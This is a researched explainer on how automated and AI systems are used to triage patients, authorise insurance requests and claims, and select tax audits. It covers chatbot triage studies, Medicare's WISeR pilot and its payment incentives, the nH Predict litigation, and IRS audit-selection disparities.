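That time saving is relative to face-to-face clinics, so a hospital that already uses teledermatology would gain less. The drop in biopsies could mean that fewer people had harmless moles cut out, that doctors sampled fewer cancers, or both. The number of cancers found per 1,000 patients on each pathway would help to show which. La Roche-Posay, a L'Oréal cosmetics brand, paid for part of the study. The results come from a conference presentation, which gives outsiders less to check than a full paper.

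HealthDay reports that false negatives (cancers classified as benign) were rare and that the researchers found no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up". It doesn't give the number of false negatives or the length of the follow-up, which a hospital considering the same step should ask for.

A skin cancer that the software misses can go undetected for longer than a study lasts. Some skin cancers, including some melanomas, grow slowly at first, so neither the patient nor a GP may notice a change for months or years. Patients who have been told that a lesion is harmless also have less reason to go back. Nobody biopsies a lesion that the software has cleared, so no laboratory result can reveal the error. Some patients will eventually go to a different hospital, and the first one may never learn of the diagnosis. Serious harm, such as spread to other organs, usually comes later still.

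If the software missed $m$ cancers and each has a probability $p$ of coming to light during follow-up, the chance that the researchers see none of them is $(1-p)^m$. With ten missed cancers, that chance is about 35% if $p$ is 10%, and about 0.1% if $p$ is 50%. These inputs are hypothetical, but they show why a record of no known misses means little without knowing the length of follow-up.

The design reversed approve-only automation. The software could refuse further care by itself, and only patients who might need more care reached a person. A teledermatologist could catch a harmless mole that the software had flagged, but nobody checked the moles it cleared for a missed cancer.

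### General chatbots as triage tools

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and soon reported that about 40 million people a day were using it. A chatbot can't book or withhold an appointment, so strictly speaking it supports the patient's decision. But someone who stays home because of its answer has in effect been triaged without a clinician.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 9–11 January, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. They wrote 60 patient descriptions, and three doctors decided the right level of urgency for each: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. They ran each description in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone played down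 the symptoms.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release from the researchers' hospital group, says that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. That figure is based on 64 answers about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and early diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The tool under-triaged 33 of the 64 (52%), and 28 of those errors were on asthma. It sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Pooling the two groups gives an under-triage rate of 17%, though that rate depends just as much on which emergencies the researchers chose.

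The asthma answers are still worrying. The patient had low oxygen and other signs of approaching respiratory failure, and the chatbot's explanations often described the attack as persistent or unstable. The chatbot still recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The alert that points users to a suicide helpline was also inconsistent. For one patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 versions of the case, but it appeared in none when the researchers added test results and vital signs.

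Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the form of the test caused some of the errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required a single letter from A to D and told the chatbot not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro's team put the original descriptions to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also rewrote the descriptions in a patient's own words and asked for either free text or a letter. For the emergencies behind the 52%, the table shows how many of 12 answers sent the patient to the emergency department:

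| Case | Original wording, one letter | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage overall | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters, and paired numbers mark where they disagreed. Every free-text answer they marked as too low was rated "within 24–48 hours". In the two symptoms-only cases, the models being tested typically told the patient to be seen that day and described when to go straight to the emergency department instead. A doctor who checked a sample considered such advice safe and disagreed with the benchmark's answer that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once.

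This weakens the 52% figure as a general measure of chatbots, but it doesn't remove the concerns about ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro's team did not test. Conditional advice also relies on the patient to check the condition. "Go now if your ketones are high" works only if the patient has a meter, uses it and understands the result.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on mental health. The researchers tested chatbots including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 invented cases. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, with a wide margin of uncertainty (1.8% to 15.9%). Over-triage made up 97% of all their errors, and they correctly triaged only about a fifth of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Two of the researchers work at Microsoft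 AI, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings.

The chatbots reported high confidence in 96% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. A system that passed only the less confident answers to a nurse would have caught none of those emergencies.

Newer models were not reliably better. When Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer versions within four model families, overall accuracy rose in two and fell in two. Gemini Pro's overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points, but it became slightly worse at recognising emergencies. No published triage test seems to cover models released since the spring of 2026, so an organisation would have to run its own test on the version it plans to use.

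All these tests gave the chatbot a complete, orderly account of the problem, which worried patients rarely provide. A randomised study by Bean and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) addresses the possible gap between a model's own skill and the results real users get with it. A user may leave out an important symptom, or mistake advice to see a doctor today for advice to wait. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that ordinary use may also improve results, because the chatbot can ask for missing facts, which their test did not allow.

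### The arguments for and against handing over

The first argument for handing triage to AI is scarcity. Liz Clow, NHS England's director of digital products, argued that the app function is necessary because the "money isn't there" to meet demand in other ways, according to Pulse's *'GP in your pocket' AI function necessary to meet patient demand*. Results from the skin clinics suggest that software can free a lot of specialist time. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, which promotes new health technology, reports that average waits fell from 11 days to 3 at practices using Smart Triage.

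Over-triage reduces those gains. ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor or the emergency department in 65% of its answers about patients who could safely have stayed at home. A national tool that did the same would fill the appointments it was meant to free. Its owner could make it less cautious, but then it would miss more emergencies. Reducing both errors requires a better system or better information about the patient.

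Supporters can fairly object that critics compare AI with an unhurried doctor whom many patients never see. People who give up in the 8am phone queue also go without care, and no study of AI triage counts them as missed emergencies. A single false reassurance may still do more harm than a single unanswered call, because a caller who gives up knows that nobody has assessed her and may try again tomorrow, while a patient told that her mole is harmless has little reason to seek help again. There may be far more unanswered calls, though, and nobody has published the figures needed to settle the comparison for England.

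Clinicians also disagree with each other. When 50 of them rated the psychiatric cases, two who rated the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time, so a patient's rating can depend on which clinician they reach. Software could rate similar cases the same way, but chatbots don't do so reliably. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its rating in 13% of answers when someone had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% when nobody had. Doctors may be just as easily swayed, but the researchers didn't test them.

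Because a national tool is consistent, a flaw in it affects everyone with the same symptoms, whereas a GP's blind spot affects only that GP's patients. ChatGPT Health similarly gave nearly every version of the asthma patient the same wrong rating. Engineers can correct such a flaw for everyone at once, which is impossible with thousands of doctors, but they have to find it first, and that depends on someone tracing what happened to the patients the software sent away.

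Patients' views depend on what they are asked to accept. In a Health Foundation survey reported by Pulse, 49% of the public were willing to use the NHS App tool. Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026), in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, surveyed 3,915 Dutch people, who rated more automated decision-making in healthcare 4.8 out of 7 for risk, 3.5 for helpfulness and 3.1 for fairness. Yet 86% of the skin-clinic patients agreed to automated decision-making. They had a specific question about one lesion, and a quick answer mattered a lot to them. Some may also have agreed because they expected a longer wait if they refused.

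## Insurance authorisations and claims

A US health insurer usually makes two decisions about an expensive treatment: whether to authorise it beforehand, and whether to pay the bill, called a claim, afterwards. Suppose a pain clinic wants to inject a steroid near a man's spine to ease his back pain. The request typically takes this route:

1. The clinic sends the insurer the diagnosis, a code for the procedure and the doctor's notes.
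2. Software checks that the man has cover, that the procedure needs approval and that nothing is missing. Incomplete requests go back to the clinic.
3. Software compares the notes with the coverage rules and, at many insurers, approves the request if they match.
4. A nurse reads the remaining requests, and can usually approve them but not refuse them.
5. A doctor who works for the insurer decides the rest and signs any refusal.
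6. After the injection, the clinic sends the claim, and software checks the codes before the insurer pays.

AI mostly acts alone at steps 2 and 3, where it approves requests or routes them. Routing can harm patients even when nothing is refused, because someone whose request is sent back for a missing page has to wait and has no refusal to appeal. Step 6 can also produce refusals in bulk, as Cigna's PxDx did, but by then the patient has had the treatment and the dispute is about money.

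Surveys show that insurers are interested in AI but not how much they let it decide. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, cites a 2025 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in its call for contractors, *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). Of the health insurers that responded in 16 states, 92% used AI or machine learning, planned to use it or planned to explore it, and 83% were working with outside companies to build it into their workflows. The 92% figure combines insurers that already use AI with those that only plan to use or explore it.

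Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts reported that a pilot tool for hip and knee procedures processed 88% of requests in real time. The figure is the insurer's own and measures speed, not accuracy.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the public insurance for Americans over 65 and some disabled people, has long paid for most procedures without prior approval. On 1 January 2026, CMS began a pilot called WISeR that changes this in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031.

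The pilot covers 13 services, according to Tahir (2026) in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. The list published in January by the law firm DLA Piper (2026) includes epidural steroid injections for pain, several kinds of implanted nerve stimulator, knee surgery for osteoarthritis, a procedure that reinforces fractured vertebrae, treatments for incontinence and impotence, and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS chose services that had published coverage rules and that it considered prone to waste or fraud. It left out emergency services and those provided only during a hospital stay.

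In each state, one technology company reviews the requests. Its AI may approve a request alone, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, so on paper WISeR automates only approvals.

CMS calls a refusal at this stage a "non-affirmation", and it can't be formally appealed. The doctor may resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company, or go ahead with the treatment and send the bill. A formal appeal is possible only if Medicare denies that bill, so a patient who can't risk paying for the injection never gets to appeal.

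Doctors don't have to ask for approval, but if they skip it, the company reviews the claim after the treatment and before Medicare pays. The clinic usually has 45 days to send its records, and the whole review can take weeks or months. Few clinics will want to take that risk with an expensive implant.

### How the contractors earn money

CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves when a request ends without a paid claim. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the components, which multiply together:

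$$\text{payment} = B \times (1 - d) \times s \times q$$

Here $B$ is Medicare's average regional spending on the treatment and everything billed with it, $d$ is a discount for refusals that Medicare would have made anyway, $s$ is the company's share, and $q$ is an adjustment for quality. For a treatment that costs $2,000, with a 3% discount, a 20% share and no quality penalty, the company earns $388 for a refusal that holds and nothing for an approval.

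The size of the share is uncertain. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the payment scheme, put it at up to 20% in March. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against WISeR, puts it at up to 25%.

CMS discourages needless refusals in several ways. It doesn't pay the company for a refusal that the company later reverses, and it takes the money back if the claim succeeds on appeal. The company gets only one payment for the same patient and treatment within 120 days, however often a doctor resubmits, and it bears the cost of every extra review. CMS also audits decisions, cuts payments for inaccurate or late ones, and can end a company's contract.

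These rules reduce the incentive but don't remove it. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 requests for the $2,000 treatment and doctors get half of the refusals reversed. The company still earns 50 × $388, or $19,400, less the cost of the repeat reviews. It would have earned nothing by approving all 100. A company loses its payment when a refusal is reversed, but it isn't fined, so the deterrent depends on how rigorously CMS audits and what it does afterwards. According to EFF, a low quality score cuts payments by only 5–10%, which would still leave the company at least $349 of the $388.

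HEALTH CARE un-covered quotes CMS's own actuary as warning that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". The publication opposes the programme, but the incentive follows directly from the payment formula. CMS points out that traditional Medicare pays doctors for every treatment they give, which rewards them for giving too many. Under WISeR, doctors have a financial reason to treat and the companies have one to refuse, so the patient depends on the clinician who reviews a refusal being influenced by neither.

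### What the released records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for documents about the pilot. It published about 1,000 pages in September, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced more than 800 others on 27 October. They include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the first three months. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, summarises the letters:

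| State | Company | What CMS complained of |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | The company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Its online portal was still not working by 5 February, a deadline that CMS had already extended |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and patterns of refusals raised questions |
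| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No letter among those released |
| Texas | Cohere Health | No letter among those released |

The companies were supposed to answer within three days, but EFF found one request in the records that had waited 83 days. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a late, compressed start and said the faults were technical and hadn't affected clinical review. The released records include no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. EFF and a member of Congress say CMS ordered a corrective plan for Virtix, but Healthcare Dive reports that Virtix denies having received one.

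Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished. It proposed to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. If it did, no requests in Ohio were refused for a short time, yet doctors there complained in March that patients in pain were waiting weeks for an answer.

Refusals were common elsewhere. According to EFF, two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. The most quoted figure, from HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*, is that one contractor in Washington state had approved only 47% of the requests it decided up to 30 March. Virtix is the only contractor there, so the figure describes that company rather than WISeR as a whole. EFF also found that Virtix refused more requests than it approved.

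WISeR's approval rate in Washington is much lower than that of Medicare Advantage plans, which approve more than 90% of requests, but the two figures cover different treatments. CMS picked the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so even a perfect reviewer would probably refuse more of them. Doctors in Washington were also new to the forms, and a request can be refused because of a missing document even when the patient needs the treatment.

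In Texas, by contrast, the contractor approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis that EFF cites in its lawsuit and the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) summarises. If the 38% not approved at first were the cases that the software passed to clinicians, then the clinicians approved more than half of them, which would be a sign of real review. Counting only the software's approvals would then badly understate how many requests met Medicare's rules.

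CMS defends the pilot by arguing that it changes nobody's entitlement. The rules for what Medicare covers are the same as before, and CMS says that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, CMS spokesperson Chris Krepich said that companies that perform poorly will face corrective action. The letters show that CMS did confront companies within weeks.

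The agency also has a strong case on cost for at least one service, skin substitutes. Financial Express, in *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, cites an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF that found skin substitutes made up $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR services in 2024. Average spending per use had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200, an increase that worse wounds are unlikely to explain.

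The clinician's signature is the weak point in this defence. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports EFF's argument that human reviewers protect patients only if they have enough time to assess each request and the authority to overrule the AI. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the reviewers have either. Figures for how long reviewers spend on refusals and how often they override them would help to settle this.

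Congress has debated WISeR but has not stopped it. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS had in effect given the companies decision-making authority over certain claims and should have submitted the programme to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

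### The fall in treatments

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of WISeR's effects, a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, on 26 October. According to HealthDay (2026), they used a database of more than 310 million patient records to count monthly visits in each state at which a traditional Medicare patient received a WISeR service. They compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, and the two years before the launch with the first six months after it.

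This design is called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{pilot}_{\text{after}} - \text{pilot}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{others}_{\text{after}} - \text{others}_{\text{before}})$$

Subtracting the change elsewhere removes anything that affected the whole country, such as a new guideline on back pain. It assumes that the pilot states would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others. The results below combine HealthDay's figures with the quarterly ones in Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*:

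| | Change in monthly visits | Change over six months | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −109.6 | −15.0% | about −21% | about −9% |
| Other listed services | −56.3 | −19.5% | about −21% | about −18% |

If the monthly changes are averages per state, the six states had roughly 6,000 fewer of these visits in the database over the half-year than they otherwise would have.

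To check whether something else had caused the fall, the researchers looked at procedures that CMS had planned to include but then left out. CMS's June 2025 list has deep brain stimulation, vagus nerve stimulation and a type of neck surgery, none of which appears on DLA Piper's list from January. The omitted procedures showed no real drop, though a general decline in elective treatment in those states would probably have affected them too.

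Neprash acknowledges that the study can't show whether patients needed the treatments they didn't get. The records count visits but don't show whether a patient who went without an injection met Medicare's criteria, or whether his doctor had decided that the paperwork wasn't worth it. Patients whose doctors never sent a request don't appear among the refusals, so nobody can check their cases by rereading the companies' files.

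Researchers could follow people with the same diagnosis in both groups of states and compare how many had surgery, took stronger painkillers or visited the emergency department. CMS has said it may monitor such outcomes. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, funded the study, and the authors disclosed ties to it and to Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts.

More than half of the early fall in injections had disappeared by the second quarter. Unnecessary injections that the reviewers had rightly stopped should not have returned, so some of the early fall probably came from patients waiting or clinics struggling with a new system. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher whom Tahir interviewed, had been getting an injection every three months for several years. In February he drove two and a half hours to his clinic, learned there that he needed approval, and had to come back about a month later. Delays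 like his cause a fall in one quarter that partly reverses in the next. But doctors may also have learned how to word their notes to get approval, in which case some unnecessary injections came back along with the necessary ones.

The pilot states got an approval requirement, companies that profit from refusals, a rushed launch and AI all at once, while the comparison states had none of these, so the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the AI.

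The approval requirement alone could explain a fall of this size. An older Medicare scheme, which didn't use these companies, introduced prior authorisation for five kinds of outpatient procedure, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections. According to CMS, Medicare's spending on these procedures fell by 31% between the second half of 2019 and the second half of 2023, from $51 million to $35 million, although the figure has no comparison group and the period includes the pandemic. Most of the documented trouble in early 2026 also had little to do with an algorithm's judgement. Unsent letters and a portal that didn't open would have delayed patients under any system. In Arizona, Medicare refused to pay for some treatments that Zyter had approved, because the tracking numbers arrived days after the approvals.

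Ohio could provide a rough test. If Innovaccer did approve every request at first, any fall there in those weeks came from having to request authorisation. A proper test would randomly assign requests within one state to review with or without AI, under the same rules and pay, and then have independent clinicians judge a sample from each group.

### nH Predict and UnitedHealth

Critics of WISeR mostly fear that AI will refuse requests too readily. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict litigation instead allege that staff treated the tool's prediction as a limit on care.

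Many older Americans go from hospital to a nursing facility for rehabilitation, and their insurer decides how long to keep paying. nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will stay by comparing them with a large database of past patients. The estimate could help a family plan, but the insurer could also use it to set the date when payment stops. An average patient's recovery time doesn't show whether this patient can climb stairs yet.

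The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors' judgement to cut off care in its Medicare Advantage plans. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care over the following year, until he died.

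The complaint also alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs derive that figure from the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. An overturn rate covers only the refusals that patients contest, which is a severe limitation here because the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

The news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length its tool predicted. If that is true, the target matters more than the tool's accuracy, because a case manager who thought a patient needed another week would have missed the target by recommending it.

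UnitedHealth denies the central claim. It says that it uses nH Predict to guide staff and families on the care a patient may need, not to make coverage decisions, and that doctors make any refusal under Medicare's criteria. A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but the insurer changed other parts of its review in the same years, and the refusal rate doesn't show which refusals were wrongful.

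In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the legal claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. As in the Cigna case, the wording of the insurer's documents was crucial. The insurer had told members in those documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so a court can ask whether they did. The ruling came before any finding on the facts.

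CMS had addressed the practice a year earlier in guidance to Medicare Advantage insurers. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but the prediction alone can't justify ending the stay. The insurer has to look at the patient's current condition.

### What state laws reserve to clinicians

Several states have put a similar principle into insurance law. The following three show how much the wording varies:

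| State | In force since | Rule for refusals on medical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care; a licensed physician or other qualified clinician must decide |
| Texas | September 2025 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make a refusal, "wholly or partly" |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal individually and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation |

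California also requires the tool to consider the patient's own medical history rather than rely solely on group data, which would rule out ending a stay only because similar patients went home on day 17. Texas has the strictest wording, since an AI recommendation that a doctor accepts arguably means the AI "partly" made the refusal, though insurers may still use such systems for administrative support and fraud detection. Arizona's rule focuses on the doctor and would most directly address denials signed in bulk.

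All three leave AI free to approve. They also leave several harder matters open:

- *Time.* None of the three sets a minimum time for a review, so an insurer can give a doctor a legal duty to think independently and 200 cases to do it in before lunch.
- *The summary.* A clinician who reads only what the AI selected from the file may exercise honest judgement on incomplete facts.
- *Other grounds.* The rules cover refusals on medical grounds. An insurer that rejects a claim over a code, a missing form or an excluded benefit may fall outside them, even if the patient can't tell the difference.
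- *Waiting.* California bars software from delaying care. Elsewhere, a request that circulates between the AI and the clinic for three weeks may not count as a refusal at all.

The biggest gap in these laws is who they protect. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. ERISA, a 1974 federal law, exempts those plans from most state insurance rules, and they cover roughly two-thirds of Americans with employer insurance. Federal law also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so a state statute would probably not have helped Lokken. WISeR's clinician requirement comes from CMS's agreements with the companies. Patients therefore need to know who funds their plan to know which protections apply, and insurance cards don't always show who that is.

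### Home, motor and travel claims

Refusing a property claim, such as one for a stolen coat, does not involve a clinician, so insurers can automate the whole decision. They must still follow the general rules on fair claims handling and, in Europe, the limits on automated decisions in data protection law.

Lemonade, a US company that insures homes and tenants' belongings, has documented its claims system in unusual detail. A customer describes the loss to a chatbot called AI Jim and records a short video. The software compares the claim with the policy, checks for fraud, and either pays or passes the case to a member of staff. Lemonade advertised a December 2016 claim for a stolen $979 coat, which AI Jim checked with 18 anti-fraud algorithms and approved, all in three seconds. In its 2020 filing for a stock-market listing, the company said that AI Jim paid or declined about a third of claims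 without human intervention.

A year later, Lemonade boasted on Twitter that its AI picked up non-verbal signs of fraud in customers' videos, and critics asked whether it was judging people by their faces. The company replied that it didn't use physical features to assess claims and never let AI reject one, which seemed to conflict with the word "declining" in its filing. It may have changed its practice since the filing, or it may have meant that only fixed rules decline claims, for example when the loss is smaller than the amount the customer has agreed to bear. Either way, customers can't rely on the assurance about AI to know whether a person read their claim.

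Customers prefer to be paid quickly, but neither AI Jim's three-second record nor the share of claims it settles shows how often its decisions were right. Honest customers who get nothing do complain, at least when the loss is big enough to be worth their time, but fraudsters who get paid don't report the error.

Errors in motor insurance claims are often in the amount paid. Some insurers use software that estimates repair costs from photographs of the damage. If it prices a repair at $1,400 and the garage charges $2,100, the driver is $700 short, but the insurer's records show an approved claim that met the target for speed. An insurer that counts only wrongful refusals and approvals will miss this error, so it has to compare a sample of automatic estimates with final repair bills.

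Travel insurance offers the simplest case. In 2017 the insurer AXA launched a flight-delay product called fizzy, which it withdrew about two years later. Fizzy paid customers automatically, without a claim, when flight data showed that their plane was more than two hours late. The rule needed no AI and required no interpretation, but a passenger who landed an hour and 55 minutes late and missed the last train home would have received nothing.

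## Tax assessments, licences and permits

Most of a tax bill, like the payout for a late flight, follows from figures and fixed rules, so a computer can work it out without AI. Judgement comes in when the tax authority doubts the figures. Suppose a cleaner with two children files a return and claims a tax credit for low-paid workers. The authority may make three decisions about her:

1. It issues an assessment, which states how much she owes or gets back.
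2. It chooses whether to check her return.
3. If it finds a problem, it decides how much to demand back and whether to add a penalty.

A mistake in a tax assessment usually costs a taxpayer a modest sum, and she can query it, but she could lose her home over a mistaken demand to repay several years of tax credits. AI has spread most as a way to choose whom to check. The resulting score has no direct effect on anyone's money, but it helps determine who will face a demand.

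The OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025) compares tax authorities in 58 jurisdictions, using data for 2023. The share using AI in some form rose from 9% in 2016 to 69% in 2023, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD sees tax agencies rapidly increasing their use of AI*. The 69% includes Ireland, which used AI to sort taxpayers' queries, as well as any country that uses a model to pick people to audit.

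Tax authorities use AI to detect evasion and fraud, assess risk, run virtual assistants and help officials with administrative decisions, according to Stenbøg's *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (2026). Fraud detection is the most common use, followed by risk assessment, according to OECD figures summarised by the tax news site RegFollower. Both help an authority choose whom to check. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) launched a tax-auditing agent in May 2026. The agent verifies data and supports reviews, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), which doesn't mention a power to assess or fine anyone.

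None of these figures shows how many assessments, audits or penalties went out without an official judging the case. An OECD official said in June 2026 that AI had cut the time some authorities need to track unpaid value-added tax (VAT) from nine months to three (Bloomberg Government, *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says*, 2026). The time saved doesn't show how many of the businesses they tracked down owed the money.

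### Assessments that no official reads

Tax authorities already receive much of the information they need from employers, banks and pension providers. Many use it to fill in the return and ask the taxpayer to confirm the result. RegFollower reports that close to 40% of authorities can prefill VAT returns and about a quarter can prefill company tax returns. Around 30% of those can give some businesses a return that needs no changes, which for VAT would be roughly one authority in eight.

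Under Simple Assessment, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, calculates a tax bill from information it already holds and sends it to people who haven't filed a return. They have 60 days to query it. The decision is automated whenever no official has looked at the person's affairs. This probably works well for someone with a state pension and one small private pension, because the rules are fixed and the taxpayer can compare the bill with her own papers.

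The weak point of automated assessment is the data. If a pension provider reports the same payment twice, the calculation will be correct but the bill will be too high. A prefilled form can also mislead by omission. A cleaner who could deduct the cost of her work clothes may accept a form that doesn't mention them and lose the deduction. The tax authority's records will show a confirmed return and no refused deduction. To find such losses, the authority would have to ask a random sample of taxpayers about their full circumstances.

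### Choosing whom to audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits very few people. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a study of how it selects them, puts the rate at 1% of individual returns in 2010 and 0.5% in 2016, after budget cuts. The algorithmic part of the selection has historically been a classifier, meaning a model that sorts returns by how likely they are to contain an error. An alternative is to predict how much tax is missing. The two can pick out very different people, as in this invented example:

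| | Cleaner claiming a tax credit | Owner of a small business |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the return understates tax | 80% | 20% |
| Amount missing if it does | $500 | $20,000 |
| Expected recovery from an audit | $400 | $4,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $100, by post | $2,000, in person |
| Expected recovery per dollar spent | $4 | $2 |

A tax authority will audit the cleaner first if its model predicts the chance of an error, and the business owner first if its model predicts the amount. It would also choose the cleaner if it wanted to avoid audits that find nothing, since these make up 20 in 100 audits of people like her and 80 in 100 audits of business owners. If money were short, it would again choose her, because postal audits bring in twice as much per dollar spent.

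The IRS conducts most audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-paid workers, by post, which is cheap. It uses in-person audits more for people on higher incomes. Between 2010 and 2019, it lost 25–40% of the examiners who do in-person audits, compared with 15% of those who do postal audits. An agency in this position can shift towards auditing poorer people without anyone deciding that it should.

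In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues (2023) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They used IRS data on about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked the estimates against records in which people had stated their race. The range of 2.9 to 4.7 reflects the uncertainty in estimating race.

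Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the EITC. Black taxpayers claim it more often, but that explains only a small part of the difference, because the IRS also audited Black claimants more often than other claimants. The researchers then simulated other ways of selecting returns. When the model looked for the most underpaid tax, it didn't select Black claimants at a higher rate. Three other choices did push their rate up:

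- minimising the share of audits that find nothing, which rewards near-certain small errors over less certain large ones;
- looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax;
- limiting how many complicated returns, such as those with business income, the auditors may take on.

None of these mentions race, and an official could defend each of them, because audits that find nothing waste honest people's time, Congress had worried for decades about wrongly paid credits, and a complicated return takes an expert to audit. The study shows that people with equally large mistakes faced unequal chances of an audit. It doesn't show that the IRS was wrong about the people it audited, many of whom had probably made mistakes.

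In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own early research supported the finding. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits of the EITC and similar credits and was changing how it selected cases. The agency could do this without new evidence about any individual taxpayer because the cause was what it had set the model to detect.

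### Tax debts that arise from silence

The IRS can complete a postal audit without an examiner. The Internal Revenue Manual, the handbook for IRS staff, describes software called Automated Correspondence Exam that opens a case, sends the letters and closes it. An examiner becomes involved only if the taxpayer replies. If she doesn't reply because she has moved house or can't work out which papers the IRS wants, the software disallows the tax credit being audited and she owes the money.

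This reverses the usual safeguard, because the refusal takes effect when she doesn't answer, even though the AI or rule that selected her return only flagged a possible error and nobody confirmed it. Failing to respond also counted against people in Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, although the IRS must first send a notice that gives the taxpayer 90 days to petition the Tax Court. People who never received the earlier letters may not receive that notice either.

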